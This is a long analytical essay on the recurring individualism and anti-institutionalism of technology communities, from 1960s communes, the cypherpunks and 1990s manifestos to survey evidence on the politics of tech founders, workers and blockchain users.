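# Why radical individualism and distrust of institutions recur in technology and AI communities

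## The ideas and the communities that have held them

Since the 1960s, groups of people who build or promote computers have repeatedly concluded that capable individuals with good tools can do without much of what governments, courts, universities, licensed professions and central banks provide. The editor of a mail-order catalogue for communes said so in 1968. Some internet advocates and cryptography enthusiasts reached this conclusion in the 1990s, as did the early builders of cryptocurrencies and a number of people who now want to develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible. They did not all believe the same thing, though much of the argument about them wrongly assumes they did.

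### Four terms

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, with some means of applying them, that shapes how people deal with one another. Examples include courts, regulators, professions and firms. An American state's medical board, for instance, has rules about who may practise and can take a licence away, so a patient can trust a doctor she has never met. In *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how people take up a practice, the practice becomes part of their relationships, and the relationships solidify into institutions that frame how they live together. On that account, people who try to avoid institutions may well end up making new ones.

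*Radical individualism* is the view that social order should come from individuals and their voluntary dealings, and that collective authority over them needs exceptional justification. In the 1960s and 1970s the libertarian activist Michael Oliver tried to found a Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific, where the government would have had no power to tax. The historian Raymond Craib writes that Minervans would have bought every service on the market, including policing and courts. Oliver also planned to exclude anyone with "collectivistic ideas". Tonga claimed the reef and seized it by force before anyone could try the plan.

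*Anti-institutionalism* is a general presumption that established institutions are obstacles to avoid or replace. Someone who thinks the medical board is too slow to discipline bad doctors is criticising one institution, and probably wants a better board. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, challenged institutions more broadly in 1996. Winner reports that Gingrich described the computer as a solvent for existing institutions in education, medicine and law, and asked an audience why expert systems could not "replace 80 percent of the legal system".

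Radical individualists often distrust institutions, but a person can hold either view without the other. Many commune members distrusted established institutions but wanted a thoroughly communal life, and many individualists revere the courts.

*Cyberlibertarianism* is the belief that digital technology will or should free people from government and bureaucracy. *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) traces it to 1990s Silicon Valley and treats it as the root of today's libertarian thinking about AI. The standard example is John Perry Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996).

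### Two manifestos

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that, as John Perry Barlow read it, made swearing online punishable by a $250,000 fine. Barlow, who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group for computer users, responded the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. In it he told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He argued that legal concepts of property, identity and movement are based on matter and enforced by physical coercion, so they could not apply online, where there are no bodies to coerce. He expected order to come from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good, and thought the Golden Rule was the one law that everyone would recognise.

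Barlow conceded that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. This concession is bigger than it sounds, because everyone online has a body and so remains subject to government. The Supreme Court, a traditional government institution, struck down the indecency provisions that had provoked him in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* in 1997.

Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, was more interested in trade than in speech. He wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988, distributed it at a cryptography conference that year, and read it in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. His argument starts from public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange messages that nobody else can read. If the network also hides where messages come from, the two can make and carry out a contract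 without learning each other's legal names. They then have to rely on reputation instead of courts and credit agencies, and the state cannot tax or regulate transactions it cannot see.

May granted that officials would object and that many of their objections would be valid. He expected criminals to use the system, and he even expected markets for assassination and extortion. "But this will not halt the spread of crypto anarchy," he wrote. The document's argument depends more on this prediction than on the cryptography, because the prediction shifts the question from whether people should want such a world to how soon it will arrive. May later said that he had deliberately copied the style of the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic reasons, and he seems to have adopted its confidence about history as well.

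### Three positions that look alike

People with these views agree readily about what they dislike, which hides how far apart they are on what should take its place.

Some are libertarians who want a small, though not necessarily weak, state that protects property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known defence of this view, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a state may protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but violates their rights if it does more. The corresponding document in technology is *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, which Esther Dyson, George Gilder, George Keyworth and Alvin Toffler published in 1994 through a think tank that Gingrich and his associates had created. The *Magna Carta* quotes the novelist Ayn Rand at length and calls for government to define property rights in cyberspace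 clearly and then defend them.

Anarchists reject all imposed authority, including the small state that libertarians accept. The economist Murray Rothbard, who coined the word "anarcho-capitalism", held that any state violates property rights, and his followers broke with Rand's over this point. Other anarchists are communal and reach decisions by consensus, which takes constant deliberate effort, whereas Rothbard's kind expect order to arise unplanned from voluntary exchange. May belongs with Rothbard, and said he expected crypto anarchy to be a form of anarcho-capitalist market. Barlow is harder to place. He rejected government online as flatly as any anarchist, but the liberties he cared about were speech and belief, and he scorned industries that claimed to own ideas. He would have disagreed with the *Magna Carta* on that last point.

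Some founders want a strong executive freed from procedure. The programmer Curtis Yarvin, who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, has argued for replacing elected government with a state that a chief executive runs like a company. Few founders go that far. A milder and much more common view is that whoever leads a project should be able to decide without committees, hearings or reviews, and that people who dislike the decision should leave. This view is hard to reconcile with individualism, because hearings and appeals do much to protect individuals from whoever is in charge.

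If a regulator took ten years to approve a drug, a small-state libertarian would abolish prior approval and leave fraud to the courts. An anarchist would also abolish the state's courts and rely on private certifiers and their reputations. A founder would put one able person in charge and have her approve the drug quickly. All three could sign the same petition against the regulator, so an observer who saw only the petition would mistake them for a single movement.

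The late David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024) is the longest treatment of the subject. *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a scathing review in the journal *Logos*, says he applied the label to Facebook, Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, Wikipedia, Edward Snowden, Peter Thiel and dozens of others. The review seems right on this point, because a category that includes both a company that makes money from its users' data and the man who exposed government surveillance will not explain much about either.

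Hedoin, in *Techno-Libertarianism and the Paradox of Politics*, also distinguishes libertarians from the older classical liberals. Classical liberals feared political power and tried to harness it with separated powers, judicial review and bills of rights. Libertarians, he argues, pretend they can do without politics, which he thinks is impossible because some people will always be able to coerce others. The charge fits May and Rothbard well but fits Nozick rather badly, because he accepted a state.

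### The communities in order

The groups overlapped in time and shared some members, so the dates are approximate.

- **Late 1960s and early 1970s, the communes.** Stewart Brand opened the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people going back to the land, with a complaint about power exercised remotely "via government, big business, formal education, church". He announced that a personal kind of power was developing in response. The media historian Fred Turner calls the people who took this route New Communalists, because they looked for social change in consciousness and had little time for politics. Their communes, he writes, tended to collapse within a year or two.
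- **1988 to the late 1990s, the cypherpunks.** They met in person around Silicon Valley and argued on a mailing list. Not all of them shared May's politics: a document he compiled for the list mentions staid Republicans and assorted leftists.
- **The 1990s, the internet advocates.** The Electronic Frontier Foundation dates from 1990, *Wired* magazine from 1993, the *Magna Carta* from 1994 and Barlow's Declaration from 1996.
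- **From 2009, cryptocurrency.** Bitcoin put into practice the cypherpunk idea of digital money without a central bank. Later projects tried to hold the rules of whole organisations in software.
- **From 2013, the network state.** The investor Balaji Srinivasan called that year for "Silicon Valley's ultimate exit", and in a 2022 book proposed that online communities acquire territory and, in time, diplomatic recognition.
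- **From about 2022, AI accelerationists.** They hold that attempts to slow AI do harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Hedoin reads as libertarian, has bureaucracy and central planning on its list of enemies.

A list like this makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Most programmers belonged to none of these groups, and over the same decades other technologists built institutions, such as the standards bodies that keep the internet's parts compatible. Survey evidence is needed to tell whether the views on the list are common in the industry or just expressed more prominently than others.

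### What the critics of the 1990s named

*The Californian Ideology*, by the London media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995), gave the mixture its first widely used name. They found it in *Wired* and in the books of Brand and his colleague Kevin Kelly, and described it as a blend of cybernetics, free-market economics and the libertarianism of the counterculture. Its believers, they wrote, held two incompatible pictures of the future at once. In one, an "electronic agora", citizens share information freely and govern themselves directly, and large corporations lose their power along with big government. In the other, an electronic marketplace, everyone becomes a free trader. Believers avoided choosing between the two through technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change along a fixed path, which made debate seem pointless.

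Barbrook and Cameron's main criticism was historical. American taxpayers had paid for much of early computing, and IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. California's electronics firms had relied on military contracts for decades. When Japanese companies threatened the American microchip industry, Barbrook and Cameron observed, its libertarian executives joined a state-sponsored cartel without visible qualms. They also objected that private networks would leave poor neighbourhoods unconnected, and cited France's Minitel, an online service that grew because the nationalised telephone company gave terminals away, as proof that there were alternatives.

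Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, replied that Barbrook and Cameron's essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that Europe's state-led technology projects had nearly all been disasters. He had a point about their remedy, and Minitel now looks like a poor model. But his reply does not refute their history, which shows that lone entrepreneurs did not build the industry unaided. That history proves less than Barbrook and Cameron supposed, because a government may be good at paying for research and still be bad at regulating the results.

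Winner supplied the other name, cyberlibertarianism, which he defined as a combination of "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" and radical right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom, social life, economics and politics. This definition is narrower than the one given earlier because it places cyberlibertarians on the political right, where Barlow, for one, does not obviously belong. The blogger Mat Duggan, in *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*, identifies four elements in Winner's essay: technological determinism, radical individualism, free-market economics, and an expectation that these together will somehow produce harmonious, decentralised communities.

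The most useful observation in Winner's essay is that cyberlibertarians tend to conflate freedom-seeking individuals with enormous profit-seeking firms. His evidence came from the *Magna Carta*, which declared that "the people" own cyberspace, explained that this meant private ownership, and then defended collaboration between cable and telephone companies. It called making those companies compete "socially elitist". Disney was then absorbing ABC, and Time Warner was absorbing Turner Broadcasting, so Winner asked what had become of the predicted collapse of large, centralised structures. One document cannot show that the whole movement conflated the two, but the *Magna Carta* was influential.

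### What counts as recurrence

Recurrence here means that a new group claims that some new tool will let individuals do without an established institution, after similar claims have disappointed. Hope that technology will set people free is much older and does not qualify by itself. In the 1940s, for example, David Lilienthal found democratic promise in electricity and phosphate fertiliser, but rural Americans were getting them from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency he helped to run.

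George Gilder wrote in 1990 that "a new age of individualism is coming", and expected networked computers to bring it by ending broadcast television. He co-wrote the *Magna Carta* four years later and, according to boundary 2 online, has since made his case again for blockchain. This repetition can be instructive, but one person repeating an idea is not enough to show that it recurs across a community. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) had already complained of similar claims that the personal computer would bring salvation.

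Disappointment is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because few of the earlier versions failed completely. The communes mostly did, but the internet of the 1990s is a mixed case. Cohen, in *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law*, grants that decentralised production of culture and software widened access to information around the world. The larger prediction, that networks of peers would replace top-down control, did not come true. A few platforms came to dominate, with new means of surveillance and manipulation. She treats WikiLeaks and the cryptocurrency projects as later "(anti-)institutional projects" in the same tradition, better at breaking things than at rebuilding them. May could fairly claim to have foreseen anonymous remailers and reputation systems, but governments still collect taxes. So "disappointed" has to mean that the promised release from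 institutions did not arrive, even where the technology worked.

There are several compatible explanations for the pattern. The field may attract people who already lean this way, as Hedoin guesses of entrepreneurs. Each community may have learned the ideas from the one before. Turner's *Cyberspace as the New Frontier* attributes the talk of an electronic frontier to deliberate work by a particular set of manufacturers, developers, consultants and academics. Investors in start-ups may reward companies that work around existing rules. Software may make leaving an institution look easier than reforming it, and Boyle (2000), in *Foucault in Cyberspace*, remarked that anyone trying to invent a technology that made libertarianism attractive would come up with the internet. Institutions have sometimes failed badly, and distrust may then be a sensible response. The beliefs may also follow from interests,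 since firms that expect to gain from lighter regulation have reason to promote them. However, Streeter (1999), in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, notes that governments have adopted some market-oriented policies over industry's opposition.

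## What surveys show about political views in technology

An industry's published writings tend to make its members look more radical than most of them are, because people satisfied with institutions have little reason to write manifestos about them. Surveys partly correct for this. They also provide evidence on two proposed causes of the pattern: the kind of people the field attracts and the interests of those who run its companies.

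### Founders in 2017

The best evidence on founders comes from *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). The researchers took the names of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and tried to survey 4,245 of them in the last week of February 2017. They received 691 responses (16%) and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. The respondents' companies had raised more than $19.6 billion, and most of the respondents were millionaires. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors, many of whom had given very large sums, and 1,636 members of the public. They registered their main predictions beforehand, so they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the answers.

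Most of the founders were fairly left-wing Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Some 83% favoured higher taxes on people who earn over a million dollars a year, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence (compared with 18% of Democratic donors), and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company.

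Broockman and colleagues measured support for libertarianism directly by asking respondents whether they would like a society where government "does nothing except provide national defense and police protection", which is very close to Nozick's minimal state. A separate question asked whether government should tightly regulate business, tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, do both or do neither. The table gives the percentages.

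| Group | Agreed with the minimal state | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute, don't regulate | Regulate, don't redistribute | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 23.5 | 17.9 | 60.1 | 2.8 | 19.3 |
| Democratic donors | 5.1 | 62.6 | 34.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Republican donors | 68.4 | 2.8 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 74.7 |
| Democrats in the public | 43.8 | 53.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Republicans in the public | 62.5 | 28.8 | 34.5 | 9.3 | 27.4 |

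Founders were the only group surveyed in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation. In Gelfand (2020), *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, Malhotra explains the idea as letting markets operate and then redistributing income. About a third of Democratic donors and of ordinary voters in both parties also chose this combination.

Many people evidently agreed with the minimal-state sentence in the first column without taking it literally. About 90% of ordinary Democrats also chose an option that taxes the wealthy to fund social programmes, so on these figures at least a third of them must have endorsed both a minimal state and a welfare state. Their higher rate of agreement with the sentence therefore may not mean that they were much more libertarian than founders. Democratic donors, who were also mostly rich, are probably a fairer comparison, and founders agreed with the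 sentence more than four times as often as they did. Malhotra (2023) writes in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that over 75% of founders explicitly rejected libertarian ideology. This is slightly overstated, because they rejected one description of a society, but the main point stands. Perhaps a fifth of founders seem to be radical individualists in the strict sense.

The survey has less evidence on distrust of institutions. More founders disagreed than agreed that government generally does a good job of running social programmes for poor people. They also preferred privately run programmes about as strongly as Republican voters did. A typical founder in 2017 was therefore happy for the state to collect the money but doubted that it should run the programmes. This is narrower than a general presumption against established institutions, and the article has no results on courts, universities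 or licensed professions.

### Principle or self-interest

Self-interest is the obvious explanation for these views, since people who run companies dislike rules that bind companies, and Broockman and colleagues accept that it matters. They also tried several ways of showing that it is not the only explanation.

Uber charges more when demand is high, and 93% of founders thought this was fair, compared with 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans in the public. To check whether founders were just being loyal to a fellow technology company, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each group about florists who raise their prices on holidays instead. Of the founders asked, 96% called this fair, while most people in both parties called it unfair. This is good evidence that founders believe in letting demand set prices. It is weaker evidence about their views on regulation, because someone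 can think higher holiday prices for flowers are fair and still want strict rules for banks.

In the second test, respondents rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that government regulation of business does more harm than good. For some of them, the researchers replaced "business" with a particular industry. The averages below are calculated from the regression coefficients in the article, and a higher number means more hostility to regulation.

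| Group | "Business" | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |

On the survey's "business" measure, founders scored 2.61 and ordinary Democrats 2.58, which is not a statistically significant difference. This fits poorly with the usual account of the survey. Founders look hostile to regulation in general only when compared with Democratic donors, who support it unusually strongly. Founders differ from ordinary Democrats in their views of particular rules, especially rules about employing people, and in their answers when asked to choose between regulation and redistribution.

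Naming the technology industry made founders more hostile to regulation, as self-interest would predict. But it had a larger effect on Democratic donors, few of whom can have a large stake in technology. Broockman and colleagues reasonably infer that founders were not giving their own industry special protection. The finance results complicate their broader argument, because founders became much more favourable to regulation when the question was about banks. Their shift was significantly larger than that of ordinary Democrats, and they ended up more supportive of regulating banks. If founders opposed regulation on principle, it is odd that their opposition weakened so much when the question was about another industry.

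The researchers added another comparison in response to a peer reviewer's comment, so it was not preregistered. It covered three industries outside technology (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas) and three areas within it (drones, self-driving cars and internet data). On a scale from 0 to 1, founders were 0.083 more opposed than Democrats to regulating the outside industries, and the gap was hardly larger for technology. This suggests that self-interest alone doesn't explain the founders' opposition to regulation. But the researchers pooled Democratic voters with Democratic donors, and the donors may account for much of the gap.

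The average answers in this comparison are more surprising than the gap between them. On a scale where 0 means that regulation should increase, 0.5 that it should stay the same and 1 that it should decrease, founders averaged about 0.28 for the outside industries and about 0.35 for technology. The average founder's answer in early 2017 was therefore between keeping regulation the same and increasing it, even for drones and self-driving cars. These averages show little sign of Barlow's or May's hostility to government.

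Finally, in March 2018, the researchers surveyed Stanford undergraduates, who were too young to have companies to protect. Stanford produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science majors, 57% wanted redistribution without tight regulation, about the same as among founders, compared with 39% of biology majors. The computer science students also agreed with founders about Uber and the florists. The researchers acknowledge that some of these students may have been thinking of their future companies, but students motivated by future wealth should also oppose taxes on the wealthy, which these students supported.

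On labour unions, however, the computer science students looked like other Democrats, so people who had never employed anyone did not share one of the founders' most lopsided opinions. That fits self-interest quite well, or at least the idea that running a company changes people's minds. Self-interest explains less well why 72% of founders wanted public-sector unions, which do not bargain with software companies, to lose influence, nearly the same as the 76% who said so of private-sector unions.

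Ferenstein has also answered the charge that founders support whatever makes them money. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, he reports interviews with dozens of founders whose opinions formed a coherent philosophy centred on optimism about the future. Eighty per cent of the founders in the survey would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. This helps explain why they favour both high taxes and weak unions, since people who expect growth to pay for everything will tax its results and resist anything they think slows it. The philosophy's coherence does little to rule out self-interest, because a coherent philosophy can also serve the interests of those who hold it. Broockman told Gelfand that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

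Overall, the tests suggest that the founders believe in markets and entrepreneurs, and not just as a way to protect one industry. The tests don't show that the founders are hostile to regulation in general, mostly because they expressed little such hostility.

### Employees

Founders are a tiny part of the industry. In a 2023 article, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling compared American tech workers with employees in every other sector. Selling described the results in an Institute for Futures Studies interview, *Unique values among workers in tech*. Only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than tech workers, and no sector was more anti-establishment.

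The second finding sounds like what the critics of the 1990s described, but Selling defines anti-establishment values specifically as a distaste for established authority and the ruling class. His examples are rejecting the mainstream media and criticising the two-party system and established politicians. A programmer who gives money to an outsider candidate because the candidate promises tougher regulators would seem to fit this definition. The same workers also favour redistribution and environmental protection, which both require large public agencies. So the study shows an unusual dislike of the people in charge, but much less clearly a dislike of institutions as such.

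Selling found that the leaders of technology companies were less conservative than business leaders elsewhere, but their employees were so far to the left that the gap between leaders and employees was the fourth largest among eighteen sectors. He thinks this gap may help explain the industry's many employee protests, and he expects that companies will have to heed their workers' values.

For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. About 52% described themselves as left-leaning, 22% as centrist and 14% as right-leaning, and the rest would not say. But 81% said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced the company's products a fair amount or a great deal. And 74% said that, under pressure, they would build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a feature that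 could be used for surveillance. The sample was not representative, and people may behave differently from how they answer a hypothetical question. Still, if these answers are roughly right, a few founders with strong views could set the direction of companies whose staff mostly disagree with them.

This may be part of why the industry has looked more libertarian than its members are. It also means that a change among founders would matter more than the same change among employees, and the 2017 survey cannot show whether founders have since changed. By 2023 Malhotra suspected that founders had moved right on several subjects, including Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, though he said he had no survey evidence. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that the largest technology donors had moved right by the 2024 election,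 while employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple still gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Donations are a crude measure of political belief, because a founder who switched parties to avoid antitrust lawsuits would look the same in the records as one who had come to believe in a minimal state.

### Outside the United States

*Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) examined the political views of tech workers outside the United States using two large survey collections, the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. These workers tended to be culturally liberal, as American tech workers are, but they did not share the Americans' economic preferences or anti-establishment sentiment. This is evidence against the idea that writing software itself makes people distrust institutions, because such an effect should appear in other countries too.

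Some of the difference may come from what researchers measure, since most Europeans have no two-party system to oppose and so can hardly show distrust that way. But the result is still the most important one here for explaining the pattern, because it separates individualism from distrust of institutions, which people often treat as one attitude. Be'ery and Epstein's *The high-tech elite?* used the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020 to map tech workers' basic values. It found that European tech workers prize individualism and openness to change, as well as universalism, which is roughly concern for everyone's welfare. So a region can have individualistic programmers who do not especially distrust the establishment.

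Both studies also found that "tech workers" is too broad a category. Developers' values differ from everyone else's, while the industry's other staff hold values much like those of managers and professionals in general. Epstein said in BFHU's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025) that the popular image of tech workers as one cohesive class is misleading. Developers are more open to change and less conservative than other people, but that is not the same as being libertarian.

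### Blockchain users

One would most expect to find the cypherpunks' successors in cryptocurrency. *Political, economic, and governance attitudes of blockchain users* (Korpas, Frey and Tan, 2023) reports on 3,710 survey responses collected between September 2021 and March 2022. Only 14% of respondents called themselves conservative or right-wing, and the rest divided about equally between "liberal or left-wing" and "neither". But their answers to a set of political questions placed 71% of all respondents in the two right-of-centre types, "crypto-libertarian" and "crypto-anarcho-capitalist".

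The scoring makes it doubtful that these results show blockchain users to be libertarians who do not know it. The range of possible scores was not centred on zero, and the respondents clustered around the middle of that range, which was labelled right-of-centre. With different cut-offs, the same answers would have classed them as centrists. The researchers mention the off-centre range, and also point out that someone can be an economic libertarian without feeling at all conservative.

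The answers to single questions are more useful. Nearly 40% of respondents thought that government regulation of crypto would almost always do more harm than good, and 30% thought that crypto needed no human governance. More than three-quarters took the cypherpunk position that it was a bad idea for a central bank to run a cryptocurrency. But a majority expected regulation to do at least some good, and working with regulators was the most popular way to get better rules, ahead of avoiding them or ignoring the law. As for their own goals, 39% said they wanted to create social change or disrupt the industry, and 29% wanted to make as much money as possible.

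The survey's respondents were volunteers. Korpas and colleagues advertised it at conferences, in forums and on news sites, presented it as a personality quiz, and offered a digital collectible as a reward. Enthusiasts were therefore probably more likely to respond than casual owners, and some people may have answered twice. If that made the sample more extreme than blockchain users in general, the moderate answers are even more surprising.

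### The case that technology was never libertarian

*Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a summer 2025 essay in American Affairs, argues that Barbrook and Cameron described the mood after the Cold War better than they described the industry, and that Silicon Valley "has never really been libertarian in the purest sense of the word". The essay relies on the 2017 survey and on Ferenstein's 2016 remark that the Valley's ideology is pro-market but not pro-liberty, and is highly "collectivist".

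The essay's clearest example is a comparison of two think tanks. The libertarian Cato Institute says it wants a free society in which individuals can pursue their own lives. The Institute for Progress, which has close ties to technology, says it wants to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress. Both may call for the repeal of the same rule, but the Institute for Progress does so because it expects society to get more done. According to the essay, a public backlash that began around 2013 split the industry into rival movements, most of which now want to work through government. In the essay's terms, the industry has become less Jeffersonian (suspicious of central power) and more Hamiltonian (interested in what a strong national government can do).

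The essay is right that "libertarian" is a bad description of most people in technology, as the survey evidence suggests, but "collectivist" is not much better. People can want good results for everyone without thinking that collective authority should produce them, and radical individualists have usually promised that everyone would benefit. The essay itself praises "high-agency individuals and the systems that let them build", which is an individualist account of where progress comes from.

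Taking part in government also doesn't show trust in it. The essay opens with the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk used to try to shrink federal agencies in 2025, as evidence that technologists no longer scorn public institutions. But people may well enter an institution because they think little of it. A founder who wants one able person in charge, without committees or reviews, can pursue that inside the state as easily as outside it. The essay also counts Srinivasan's network state as a civic experiment because he wants to build new governments and has not given up on governing. That may show he is not an anarchist, but someone who proposes to replace existing states is still a good example of anti-institutionalism.

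Stronger evidence comes from the Institute for Progress, which has worked with the National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding research and has argued for changes at the Food and Drug Administration that would speed up clinical trials. These are attempts to make particular institutions work better, and critics are wrong to treat every such proposal as cyberlibertarian. It is hard to tell from the essay how much of the industry thinks this way, because its author identifies with the industry and sorted the movements with a small invited group on the eve of the 2024 election. The author also warns that sweeping distrust of institutions, combined with stubborn individualism, would fail to win over the public, so the attitude is evidently common enough to worry a sympathetic insider.

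### How far selection explains the pattern

Young people sort themselves into careers by politics. *The Politics of Aspiration* (Keskintürk, 2026) used surveys of 9.5 million American students, taken between 1976 and 2010 just before their first college classes. By 2010, the relationship between students' political ideology and their intended careers was about 71% as strong as the relationship between their race and their intended careers. Those who hoped to be clergy or soldiers leaned right, while those who hoped to be artists or professors leaned left. Sorting was two to three times as strong among students from the richest families as among those from the poorest, perhaps because students who don't have to worry about money can more easily choose a career that suits their politics.

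Future engineers and business executives, however, hardly leaned either way. Keskintürk measured ideology mainly on a single left-right scale, where a student who wants high taxes and light regulation has no obvious place. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that technology attracts a political type than it first appears. The Stanford survey found a difference because it measured views on regulation and redistribution separately. The two results are compatible if technology attracts people with an unusual combination of views that cancel out on a left-right scale.

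Students may also pick up these views early. Stanford undergraduates can declare a major whenever they like, so a student who declares one after two years among aspiring founders may have learned to admire entrepreneurs at Stanford. Selection also continues after people choose a career. Broockman and colleagues include in their theory who succeeds in an industry and how working in it affects people, and investors, who have their own incentives, influence who gets to be a founder. The 2017 sample under-represented companies that had closed, so it largely misses the views of founders who failed.

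Selection seems a decent explanation for the industry's liking for markets, entrepreneurs and change, but a weaker one for its distrust. Selling told the Institute for Futures Studies that the anti-establishment profile belongs to the tech profession rather than coming from the firms, and suggested that it might come from growing up in online culture, from university or from high intelligence. But European developers also grew up online, went to university and are presumably about as intelligent. Distrust of the establishment did not appear in the European data, which suggests that these factors are not enough to produce it.

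The remaining explanation could be American conditions. The United States has the two-party system that its tech workers reject, the most developed venture capital industry, and communities that grew directly out of the communes and the cypherpunks. Its institutions also have a record of failures. The same sort of independent-minded person may go into software everywhere but become hostile to institutions only where there is a tradition of hostility to join, or good reason for it. Surveys taken at one moment cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

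A better test of selection is under way in Germany. In *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, a plan registered in February 2026, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan propose to use a long-running panel study that interviews the same people every year. They will compare future tech workers' values before university, after they enter it, and once they have jobs. If the distinctive values are there from the start, selection is the likely cause, and if they grow with time, education or work is. Even a clear answer would not settle the American part of the problem, because Germany is one of the places where the distrust may be absent.

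## How the ideas passed from one community to the next

American technologists may distrust established institutions partly because they have a tradition of distrust to join. Historians and journalists have traced two paths by which this tradition was passed on. One runs from the communes of the 1960s to *Wired* magazine. The other runs from a small Californian movement of technological optimists through the cypherpunks to cryptocurrency. A branch of this second path leads to the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong, where much early discussion of risk from advanced AI took place. There is much more evidence for the first path.

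### From the communes to *Wired*

In the late 1960s, two overlapping movements of young Americans rejected the bureaucracies that they blamed for the Cold War and Vietnam. Turner (2005), in *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, distinguishes them by their methods. The New Left organized as political movements usually do, writing statements, forming parties, choosing leaders and holding news conferences. The New Communalists concluded that they could do without politics, and set out to build model communities and to alter their own consciousness with small tools such as stereos, slide projectors and LSD.

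Americans founded roughly 600 communes in the two centuries before 1965, and between 2,000 and 6,000 in the next seven years. A co-founder of one in Colorado wrote, "There is no political structure in Drop City," and trusted cosmic forces to make things work out. Few of the communes lasted more than several years. According to Turner, historians and sociologists have attributed this to the lack of structure and leadership in many non-religious communes, the recession that began in 1973, and the departure of American troops from Vietnam that same year. The communes that lasted tended to have highly structured governance and often a religion.

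In *Don't Be Evil*, a 2017 interview with the magazine *Logic*, Turner puts more weight on the communes' lack of rules. He argues that a group without bureaucracy, hierarchy and politics has no explicit way to negotiate who gets what, so charisma and unspoken power determine it. Many of the communes he studied ended up authoritarian, with charismatic men in charge and women in the back looking after babies. The survival of the structured communes supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a shared religion could have produced both their structure and their longevity, and a recession would have hurt well-run communes too.

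Stewart Brand, who had just inherited $100,000 in stock, started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 for people settling on communes. The first issue listed 133 items, from a one-man sawmill to a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard calculator. Brand told readers where to buy the items rather than selling them himself. Readers sent in reviews and wrote letters to one another. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner calls this a "network forum", a place where members of scattered groups can talk and come to see themselves as one network. He argues that it let people on communes see their ambitions as equal to those of high-technology researchers, and let the researchers see their circuits as tools for changing consciousness. Brand sold more than 1.5 million copies of the catalog in four years, far more than the communes could have bought.

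Brand's next forum was the WELL, a text-only discussion system that users dialled into from 1985. Larry Brilliant, who had once lived on a commune, ran a company that sold conferencing software and wanted a ready-made group of users to test it on. Turner reports that the WELL's first managers, Matthew McClure, John Coate and Cliff Figallo, were all veterans of The Farm, a commune in Tennessee. The Farm's members had stopped pooling their resources in 1983 because they were in debt and no longer comfortable with their founder's extraordinary authority. The three men used as little authority on the WELL as they could. They could expel members but did so only three times in six years, and let each person back. Anyone who disliked another member's posts could hide them with a "Bozo filter", so software partly replaced rules. This link has the best evidence of any in either line, because the same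 people carried a wariness of authority from one community to the next.

People also had practical reasons to join the WELL. In the early 1980s workers in the Bay Area's computer industry stayed in a job for two or three years on average, and on the WELL they could build a reputation and hear about their next job. The WELL gave free accounts to journalists from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and many other publications, which Turner thinks greatly increased its influence on how the public saw computer networks. It was small, with about 600 users in 1985 and 6,600 in 1992, when some seventy people wrote half of everything on it.

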